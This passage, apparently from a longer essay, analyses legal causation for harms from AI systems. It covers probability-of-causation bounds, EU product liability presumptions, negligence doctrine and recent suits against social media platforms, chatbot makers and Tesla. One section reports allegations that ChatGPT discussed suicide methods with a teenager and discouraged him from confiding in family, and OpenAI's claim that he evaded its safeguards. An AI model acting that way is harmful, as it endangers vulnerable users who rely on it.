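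Let *p*₁ be the risk with exposure and *p*₀ the risk without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that if exposure is random, then

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PC ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

In the example, the lower bound is (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.03, or one third, and the upper bound is 1. Two quite different effects of the app would produce these results.

| Out of 10,000 people | If the app never protects anyone | If the app protects as many as possible |
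|---|---|---|
| Depressed with or without the app | 200 | 0 |
| Depressed only with the app | 100 | 300 |
| Depressed only without the app | 0 | 200 |
| Not depressed either way | 9,700 | 9,500 |
| Probability of causation | 1/3 | 1 |

In both columns, 300 people become depressed with the app and 200 without it. A larger experiment would not help, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the app in the same year. Tian and Pearl also prove that these are the tightest bounds the data allow without further assumptions.

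If exposure never protects anyone, the probability of causation is exactly the lower bound, here one third. That assumption may be reasonable for a poison, but it is much less plausible for a companion app, which might keep some lonely people from becoming depressed. A developer who argues that the app helps many users may therefore strengthen the claimant's case. If the app protects *k* people in 10,000, it must harm 100 + *k* to produce the same average, so the probability of causation is (100 + *k*) / 300, which exceeds one half when *k* is greater than 50.

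### Narrowing the range

Information about the claimant can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation. *Stratified Analysis of `Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) calculates the bounds separately for groups of similar people and then combines them. Suppose half the participants in the app study had a history of depression, and the app raises their risk from 2 to 5 per cent but lowers the other half's risk from 2 to 1 per cent. The overall risks are still 3 per cent with the app and 2 per cent without it. But for a claimant with a history of depression, the probability of causation is at least (5 − 2) / 5, or 60 per cent.

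Records of ordinary use can help too, because experiments often include people who would never have chosen the product. Suppose that outside the experiment, 40 per cent of adults use the app and 4.5 per cent of these users become depressed, compared with 2 per cent of non-users. The experiment shows that 2 per cent of all adults would become depressed if none of them used the app. Non-users already have that risk, so the people who choose the app must also have a risk of 2 per cent without it. The app therefore raises their risk from 2 to 4.5 per cent, and the probability of causation is at least 56 per cent. Tian and Pearl's general formula combines experimental and observational data in this way.

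Data on a step between exposure and harm, such as whether users began to sleep badly, can also narrow the range. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) derives upper bounds from such data. None of these methods guarantees an exact answer, but a narrower range may be enough to decide a lawsuit.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. The lower bound equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀, so it exceeds one half exactly when RR exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used this threshold as a test of legal responsibility. The app's risk ratio is 1.5, so a court that applied this test would reject the claim.

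A risk ratio above 2 is good evidence for a claimant who resembles the people studied. A ratio below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) credits this point to 1989 work by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, concludes that a court should weigh such a figure alongside the other evidence. For the app, that evidence might include the claimant's medical history and conversations with the chatbot.

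Greenland and Robins also objected that a risk ratio can entirely miss cases where an exposure brings forward harm that would have happened later anyway. This objection applies even if the exposure never protects anyone. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with four people. Person A is exposed and dies during the study. A's unexposed twin also dies during the study, but later. Person B is exposed and survives, as does B's unexposed twin. The exposure hastened A's death, but one person died in each group, so the risk ratio is 1, which suggests that the exposure had no effect.

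The same could be true of the app. Even if it never prevents depression, the app may have brought on depression months sooner in the 200 users who would have become depressed anyway. The probability that the app caused a depressed user to become depressed *within the year* would then be one third, but the probability that it caused the depression to occur *when it did* could be as high as 1. Greenland and Robins concluded that population data cannot determine this second probability without assumptions about how the exposure works. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat a risk ratio of 2 as a minimum.

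### When nobody knows which defendant was responsible

Courts sometimes relax the rules of proof when a claimant cannot realistically meet them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. Neither hunter was more likely than not to have fired it, so the usual rule would have cleared both. California's Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole loss.

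This reasoning would fit some harms from AI. Suppose a patient asks two companies' AI assistants about a medicine, both carelessly recommend a dangerous dose, and the patient takes it after reading only one of the answers. If nobody can tell which one, the patient is in much the same position as the injured hunter. Shifting the burden of proof would also give both companies a reason to produce their logs, which might show when the patient opened each answer.

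The approach fits the companion app less well. In *Summers*, one of the two defendants had certainly caused the injury. If a user with depression had used two companion apps, neither app might have caused the depression, and shifting the burden of proof would then make the companies pay for illness that would have occurred without them. Or both apps may have contributed a little, and it would be a mistake to look for a single one responsible. Some courts deal with combined causes by asking whether each was a substantial factor in the harm.

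*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible defendants. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that about 200 companies sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for the cancer she developed as an adult. She could not identify the maker of her mother's pills. The companies she sued might not have included that maker, so the California court did not simply apply *Summers*. It held that if a claimant sues companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills.

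A company may therefore pay people it never harmed. But over many cases, it should pay for about as much harm as its own pills caused. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further and did not let a maker of DES avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills in question.

Dividing damages by market share works for DES because the companies used the same formula, so their pills were about equally dangerous. AI systems differ much more. Suppose app X has 80 per cent of the market and raises its users' risk of depression by 0.5 percentage points, while app Y has 20 per cent and raises it by 3 points. For every 10,000 users in the market, X causes 40 extra cases and Y causes 60. Under a market-share rule, X's maker would pay 80 per cent of the damages even though X caused 40 per cent of the harm, and Y's maker would have too little reason to make Y safer.

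When people use several systems, it is also unclear whether a court should measure market share by users, hours or messages. The systems' effects may overlap, so that giving up one app makes little difference while the others remain. Unlike the makers of DES, AI companies usually have account records showing who used which system, so a court should rarely need market shares while those records exist. If a harm takes years to appear and the companies have deleted their logs by then, the claimant may be in a position much like Sindell's.

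### Paying for a lost chance

Another approach treats the lost chance of a better outcome as the injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), doctors were late to diagnose a man's lung cancer, which reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so his family could not show that the delay more likely than not caused his death. Washington's Supreme Court still let the case go to a jury.

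Courts that accept this approach often multiply the full loss by the reduction in the chance, here 14 per cent. This can still pay too little. Of 100 such patients, 75 die after a delay and 61 die without one, so the delay causes 14 extra deaths. Paying 14 per cent to each of the 75 families amounts to only 10.5 full awards. If delay never saves anyone, courts could make the totals match by using the probability of causation for those who died, which is 14/75, or about 19 per cent.

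In the app example, if the developer paid each of the 300 depressed users a third of their loss, it would pay the equivalent of 100 full awards, matching the app's net effect of 100 extra cases. Under the doubling rule, it would pay nothing. If the app instead raised the risk from 2 to 5 per cent, the developer might have to compensate all 500 depressed users in full for 300 extra cases. Proportional payment therefore gives developers better incentives than an all-or-nothing rule. Its drawback is that a user whom the app harmed gets only a third of their loss, the same share as a depressed user it did not harm.

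In the tenant case, on the day the assistant sent the incomplete claim, the tenant seemed to have lost a 98 per cent chance of approval because of the omission. But once a reviewer learns of the officer's error, the lost chance falls to zero. A court would have to decide which date to use when assessing the loss. This problem seldom arises in medicine because doctors can almost never discover which patients a prompt diagnosis would have saved, so the patients' lost chances stay uncertain.

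Few claims against AI companies could currently rely on this approach. Many US courts that accept it limit it to medical cases, and the House of Lords, then England's highest court, rejected it even in a medical case, *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

### Presumptions in the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law, counts software as a product. A claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove through presumptions, which are conclusions that a court must accept unless the other side disproves them.

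- **Defect.** A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- **Causal link.** A court presumes a link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question".
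- **Either or both.** A court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity, for example, makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what remains to be proved is likely.

According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, courts judging whether proof is excessively difficult will consider, among other things, whether the product uses machine learning and how complex the causal chain is. Claims about the delayed effects of AI systems could often qualify as excessively difficult to prove.

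Only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data count as damage, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Depression could therefore support a claim against the companion app's developer. The tenant's refused rent support and lost tenancy would probably not support one, unless the eviction also led to a recognised illness. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly states that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

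The time limits allow for harm that appears late. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### When the rules take effect

The new rules cover products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", and the old directive covered those placed before that date, so neither covered 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

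An AI assistant that was already on the market stays under the old law. Courts may have to decide whether a major update turns it into a new product.

EU countries must also write the directive into national law by 9 December, and some will be late. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), but Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The delay matters because a directive does not by itself give a person a claim against a private company. National courts can interpret existing law in line with the directive, but only as far as that law's wording allows.

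The national laws may also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's June survey, found that draft laws varied on disclosure, on compensation for non-material harm and on whether companies can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over careless conduct rather than a defective product. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).

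Members of the European Parliament still disagree about that decision. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. For now, a claim like the tenant's depends mainly on ordinary national law.

### Who gains and who pays

Presumptions matter most when neither side can prove its case. If we know only that the companion app raises the risk from 2 to 3 per cent, the probability of causation lies between one third and 1. Neither the claimant nor the developer can show whether that probability is above or below one half, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

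Suppose a court finds the app defective and accepts that such a defect typically causes depression. Without a presumption of causation, all 300 depressed users lose, including at least 100 whom the app harmed. With the presumption, all 300 may win, including up to 200 who would have become depressed anyway. If the developer can prove that the app never protects anyone, the probability that it caused a given user's depression is one third. That might be enough to rebut the presumption, and all 300 would lose again. The European Union's directive has no rule for paying a third of each loss, so the presumption shifts the risk of error between users and developer without reducing it.

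The presumption could also fall on the wrong company. Suppose a user had three companion apps and could show a defect in only one, perhaps because its developer kept the best records. That developer may have to pay for the whole loss, because the directive does not reduce a company's liability when a third party's conduct also contributed. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others, but it bears the shares of any that have gone bankrupt.

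There is still a good case for presuming a defect. The developer knows which version of the app the claimant used, has the test results and can often rerun the system, while the claimant usually has none of this. The threat of a presumption gives the developer a reason to disclose the evidence, which makes mistakes less likely.

The case for presuming a causal link is weaker when the harm, like depression, is common and has many causes. Much of the relevant evidence then concerns the claimant's own life, and the developer's logs may contain little of it. The directive also lets a company obtain evidence from the claimant if it has shown a need for it. This could help, though in this example it might mean handing over medical records and private conversations. Courts could reduce the risk of holding the wrong company liable by reading "typically consistent" narrowly. The presumption would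 still clearly cover a user who overdoses after following an assistant's dangerous dosing advice. But a user who becomes depressed after a year with a defective companion app should probably need further evidence, such as a change in mood that closely followed a change in the app.

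## How negligence law limits responsibility for consequences

Presumptions and market shares help claimants who cannot prove what harmed them. In other cases, a company's carelessness clearly led to a harm, but through a long series of other people's decisions. Courts then have to decide how far the company's responsibility extends. Most of the rules for deciding this come from negligence law, which deals with harm caused by carelessness.

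In the tenant case, the defendant would be the company behind the assistant, because an AI system cannot be sued. The tenant would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, was careless, and caused the loss through that carelessness. The claim could fail before the court considered causation, since courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. If the court accepted the duty and the carelessness, the tenant would still have to prove causation.

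### Why causation has two stages

Courts in the English-speaking world usually analyze causation in two stages. They first decide cause in fact, normally by applying the but-for test. They then decide proximate cause, which is whether the harm is connected closely enough to the careless act for the defendant to be liable.

The first stage compares events with what would have happened had the defendant been careful. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction with notes for judges, explains that "conduct" here means the culpable act, not an innocent event such as an alarm clock failing to ring and so putting someone at the scene of an accident. The right comparison for the assistant is therefore a world in which it sent a complete claim (the reference action), not one in which nobody built it.

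The second stage exists because but-for chains have no natural end. The tenant would not have lost the home if the landlord's grandparents had never met. The eviction could also lead the tenant's daughter to change schools, take up climbing there and break her leg ten years later. In a decision quoted in the notes to the instruction, the California Supreme Court observed that one could trace causes "back to the dawn of humanity", so courts need other grounds for deciding where to stop.

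Lawyers use many phrases for those grounds, such as that a proximate cause must be direct, must not be remote, or must have foreseeable effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often treat such phrases as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they are not.

### Foreseeable harm and coincidence

*The Wagon Mound* (1961) is the best-known case on foreseeability. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding later ignited the oil, and the fire damaged a wharf. The courts accepted that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The operators were therefore not liable for the fire, although the spill had caused it.

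A defendant can be liable for harm that happened in an unforeseeable way if that kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody could have expected, but the workers' employer was liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. This matters for AI agents because a developer can seldom predict which page an agent will misread, but can easily foresee that an incomplete claim may cost someone rent support.

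Many American courts limit liability for negligence with the harm-within-the-risk test. The court identifies the risks that made the conduct careless, then allows liability only for harms that result from those risks. Handing a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child may shoot someone. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the adult is not liable for the injury, because the gun's weight is not what made the act careless.

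The tenant's loss passes this test easily, but the daughter's broken leg fails it. Leaving a required document out of a claim for rent support is careless mainly because the office may refuse the claim and the tenant may then be unable to pay the rent.

Negligence law also does not hold people responsible for harm that their carelessness caused only by coincidence. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram and injured the driver. The town argued that the driver was partly to blame, because at a lawful speed the tram would not yet have reached the tree. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected this argument. Speeding had put the tram under the tree at that moment, but speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall on a tram.

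The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related pattern in which courts do not hold people liable for harm that their act made no more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, the assistant's choice of the portal over the less reliable post reduced the risk of losing the claim, although it was a but-for cause of the loss.

### Remoteness and delay

Courts also treat some consequences as too remote for a careless party to be liable for them. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a railway carelessly set fire to its own woodshed, and the fire spread to a house 130 feet away. New York's highest court held that the railway did not have to pay for the house. Many other courts declined to follow the decision, since fires commonly spread to nearby buildings.

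An act can be a legal cause of harm that appears much later. California's jury instruction requires a cause to be more than a "remote or trivial factor", and the Judicial Council of California warns that these words could mislead a jury in an asbestos case, where people fall ill many years after exposure. The jury might wrongly conclude that the delay alone defeats the claim. The same reasoning applies to AI. If eight months pass between an incomplete claim and an eviction, other causes have time to intervene and evidence becomes harder to find, but the delay itself is not a reason to deny responsibility.

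### Vulnerable victims

Under the thin-skull rule, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full harm, even if a healthier person would have recovered quickly. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a criminal case, a man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. England's Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction and treated her beliefs as part of the person he had attacked.

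The rule is hard to reconcile with foreseeability, because the extent of the injury may be a surprise. Courts usually require only that some injury of that kind was foreseeable. If losing the home makes the tenant seriously ill because of an existing heart condition, the assistant's developer could not escape liability for the illness merely by showing that most people would have stayed healthy. But the rule covers only the harm the defendant's conduct added. If the heart condition would have caused the same illness anyway, the conduct fails the but-for test.

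### Does the landlord break the chain?

A later act by another person can end the defendant's responsibility, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven conditions that a later human act must meet to count as one. The table applies them to the landlord's filing and the benefits officer's error.

| Condition | Landlord's filing | Officer's error |
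|---|---|---|
| Happens after the defendant's act | Yes | Yes |
| Contributes significantly to the harm | Yes | Yes, if the office relied on the wrong figure |
| Does not follow from a motive the defendant supplied | Doubtful, because the refusal left the rent unpaid | Yes |
| Is highly culpable, and usually intentional | No, because the filing was lawful | No, because the officer was merely careless |
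| Is a voluntary bodily movement | Yes | Yes |
| Is free of threats, necessity and legal duty | Yes | Yes |
| Comes from a responsible person | Yes | Yes |

Neither act is culpable enough to break the chain of causation. This is especially clear for the landlord, since filing over unpaid rent is an ordinary response to a refusal.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove that the other person's later misconduct was a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation. An instruction discussed in the California Court of Appeal's *Martinez v. Vintage Petroleum, Inc* (1998) defines extraordinary as "unforeseeable, unpredictable, and statistically extremely improbable". If landlords file after half of all refusals, as in the earlier invented figures, a filing does not meet any part of that definition.

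The Washington Court of Appeals (2022) considered whether the later act created a different type of harm, was extraordinary, and operated independently of the situation the defendant created. The landlord's filing led to the type of harm that a refused claim tends to cause, and the filing depended on the unpaid rent.

The result could change if the landlord set fire to the building for the insurance money, because arson is a deliberate crime and the missing document would have had little to do with it. But a crime does not always protect the first defendant. Courts often hold a security company liable for a theft if it carelessly left the building unlocked, because the risk of theft is what made its conduct careless.

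So far, these rules have concerned people. Suppose the benefits office had used its own AI system to enter the tenant's income. That system could hardly meet the conditions on culpability and responsibility, so its error would be even less likely than the officer's to break the chain of causation. A company is therefore unlikely to escape liability just because another company's agent acted after its own.

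### The substantial-factor test

Proximate cause would therefore probably not protect the assistant's developer, but the first stage still might, because the assistant's error fails the but-for test.

California courts use the substantial-factor test when causes overlap. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it, but judges should omit that sentence when independent causes operated at the same time and each was enough alone to cause the harm. In the simple tenant model, a jury could then find that the assistant's error was a substantial factor despite the officer's error.

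According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts mostly hold nobody liable when two omissions would each have been enough to cause the harm. In a standard example, a garage fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver then fails to press the brake pedal. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have made a difference on its own. The developer could use this rule by arguing that leaving out a document was also an omission, while the tenant could reply that the assistant acted by sending an incomplete claim. Liability could depend on which description a court accepts, even though the facts and consequences are the same, which is a weakness in the law.

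The word "substantial" was meant to help claimants whose harm had overlapping causes, but some defendants have used it to argue that a but-for cause was too small to count. Courts rejected this argument in the decisions quoted in the California notes. A contribution must be more than negligible or theoretical, but even a very minor force is enough if it does cause harm.

### Is proximate cause fact or policy?

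Lawyers disagree about what courts are doing at the second stage, proximate cause. On one view, cause in fact settles the causal question, and proximate cause is a decision about how much responsibility is fair or useful. California's Supreme Court takes roughly this view, saying that proximate cause is ordinarily concerned with policy considerations, "not with the fact of causation". William Andrews, a New York judge, was blunter in his dissent in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), calling the choice of where to stop tracing consequences "practical politics".

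Hart and Honoré, whose work inspired Wright's NESS test, thought courts mostly apply ordinary ideas about causation. In everyday life, people also stop looking for causes when they reach a deliberate act or a remarkable coincidence. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that causation is a matter of degree, so a cause's contribution can gradually fade as other factors accumulate.

Only some limits on liability seem to be about causation. Whether speeding makes a tree more likely to hit a tram is a factual question. But courts may hold people liable for remote consequences they intended and not for the same consequences of a careless act. The physical chain of events can be identical in both cases, so the difference must come from a judgement about the person. Supporters of the causal view can reply that such judgements also affect what ordinary people call a cause, as the experiment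 with the professor's pen suggests. But this describes how people use the word "cause" and doesn't show that the intention changed what happened.

The distinction affects whether a legal finding can be reused. A finding that the portal reduced the risk of a lost claim could help a developer train the assistant, but a finding that the landlord's conduct was too wicked for the developer to be responsible gives almost no information about how well the assistant works.

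### A trial over the design of social media

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury applied the substantial-factor test to software that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley, had used since childhood. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, though Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) gives her age on Instagram as 11. She said compulsive use had contributed to her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

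Meta blamed other causes. The plaintiff's medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube emphasized how little she used the disputed features. Its data showed that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos, for about one minute a day on average since the feed launched in 2020.

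Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for content that other people post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes jury instructions saying that the companies could not be liable for allowing third-party content or even for recommending it to K.G.M. They could be liable only if careless design or operation of the platform was a substantial factor in her harm. The disputed features included Instagram's infinite scroll, which supplies posts without a stopping point, and YouTube's autoplay.

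Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led the plaintiff to content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl declined to end the case before trial on that ground. A feature can cause harm by keeping someone watching, even if the content is also harmful. Courts had already refused to give platforms immunity just because a harm would not have occurred without other people's content.

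Kuhl's causal reasoning is sound. In a simple model,

harm = infinite scroll and harmful content

both factors pass the but-for test, and immunity for one does not stop the other from being a cause. School districts suing in federal court made a related argument in *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), where they said they did not have to rule out every alternative cause in order to avoid Section 230.

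It is much harder to show that infinite scroll was a factor in one person's depression. The ideal experiment would remove infinite scroll for some users while leaving the ranking of posts unchanged. The experiments on X and Facebook changed the ranking or replaced the whole feed, so they provide little evidence about the effects of infinite scroll.

The plaintiff's side relied on experts, internal documents and her own testimony. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl had considered whether experts could tell juries that social media causes such harms. She drew on an earlier appeal about diesel exhaust and cancer, which held that population studies show only associations and that inferring causation from them takes informed judgement. An expert may make that judgement even when no published study has reached the same conclusion, provided the reasoning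 is sound. A trial judge may exclude an expert whose reasoning is unsound, as happened in a case about diabetes drugs where the expert relied on a single study and admitted that its result could have been due to chance.

This standard keeps out the worst evidence, but jurors must still resolve a dispute that divides researchers. A further claim, that the companies had failed to warn users, depended on what would have happened if they had warned them, which was especially uncertain. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. She may well have been right, but parents looking back on a child's illness are likely to overestimate how differently they would have acted.

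### The verdict and the appeals

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta shows that they found both the company's negligence and its failure to warn to be substantial factors in harming K.G.M. They reached the same conclusions about YouTube. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented, according to Manila Bulletin's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

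They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Meta's share was 70 per cent and YouTube's 30 per cent.

The *Verdict Form* for damages required the jurors to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube, with no line for the plaintiff's family, Snap, TikTok or the content she saw. Like Shapley values, the resulting shares depend on who is included in the division, so they do not mean that Instagram caused 70 per cent of her illness.

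The verdict also does not show that either product was the main cause of her illness. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, which Calvert quotes, objected that childhood abuse can make a person more vulnerable to mental illness and that most children who use social media do not have severe problems. These facts are relevant to whether her depression would have been just as bad without the disputed features. But if the features did make it worse, the companies cannot use her vulnerability as an excuse under the thin-skull rule.

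The companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that YouTube's lawyers considered features such as likes, notifications and curated feeds to be protected speech. Kuhl refused both requests in June. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports that she found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of content. A judge at this stage only checks whether the evidence could support the verdict, so her ruling is not a second finding that Instagram caused the harm.

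Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would too (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). The appeals will probably focus on the distinction between design and content. An appeal court could overturn the verdict on that ground without deciding whether social media harmed K.G.M.

### Later cases mostly settled

In June 2026, more than 3,300 related suits were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 more in a federal court in the state. Courts choose a few test cases to help the parties estimate what the other suits are worth, but the next test cases in Los Angeles produced no verdicts.

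A Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his case against Meta days before a trial in July (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). A trial over two other teenagers' claims began with jury selection in late October. Meta settled with one of them just before the trial and, two days into it, with the other (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

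In the federal litigation, a judge let a Kentucky school district's negligence and public nuisance claims proceed (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). The first school district chosen for trial later settled with all the companies. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory.

These payments are weak evidence about causation. A company may settle a claim it expects to win, because a loss would encourage thousands of others to demand more. A claimant with good evidence may settle to avoid years of appeals. Courts can also impose penalties for something other than causing an injury. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety, which did not require proof that an app had made a particular child ill. A judge there later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to take measures to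 protect young users (Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*).

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

These questions are more pressing when someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. She alleged that the product had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexualised relationship and failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide.

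Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and several other families' lawsuits, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their causal argument relies heavily on the record of his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept talking even though OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before releasing the model he used.

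OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had considered suicide for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards. OpenAI therefore disputes cause in fact and also argues that unforeseeable misuse breaks the chain of causation.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own free act and therefore as a superseding cause, but there are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse. Families can also argue from the harm-within-the-risk test that if a developer was negligent because its chatbot's safeguards fail people at risk of suicide, then suicide is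 the harm those safeguards should have prevented, and it should not excuse the developer.

OpenAI's argument about foreseeability therefore looks weaker than its argument about cause in fact. A company that scans messages for self-harm can hardly claim that self-harm was unforeseeable, though it could still argue that this user's conduct was unusual. But it is very hard to establish what would have happened if the chatbot had responded differently. The company could rerun the conversation with a safer version to check whether it would have ended the conversation or alerted someone, but no rerun can show whether the boy would then have confided in a parent, turned to another source or changed his mind.

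Separating design from content is also less natural with chatbots than it was in the Instagram trial, because the company's own model writes a chatbot's replies, while other users wrote what K.G.M. saw. This may make Section 230 less useful to AI companies, but it makes their free-speech arguments more prominent.

### Dividing fault between a driver and Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered an accident in which a person and an automated system had both failed. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on a Florida road in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

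Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee, because he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on a road it was not designed for, and that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

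The driver's negligence came after Tesla's design decisions, but it did not break the chain of causation. Driver inattention is a foreseeable result of a system that steers and brakes for long periods. The division of fault also differed from the one in the Instagram case. The driver, McGee, had settled and was not a defendant at trial, but Florida law allowed the jury to assign him a share.

These percentages measure fault as well as causation. If the driver's inattention and Tesla's design were both necessary for the crash, each had a Shapley value of one half and a leave-one-out credit of 1. Jurors gave the driver a larger share because they considered his conduct worse. The split may be fair, but using it as a training penalty would understate the value of a safer design, as Shapley shares can.

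### Applying foreseeability to AI agents

An agent that learns its own methods can surprise the people who built it. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) gives several examples, including a program for analysing breast cancer that found useful signs in the tissue around the tumour, where pathologists had not expected them. Scherer warned that victims could be left without compensation if a court decided that what a system learned after leaving its designers was unforeseeable and treated that learning as a superseding cause.

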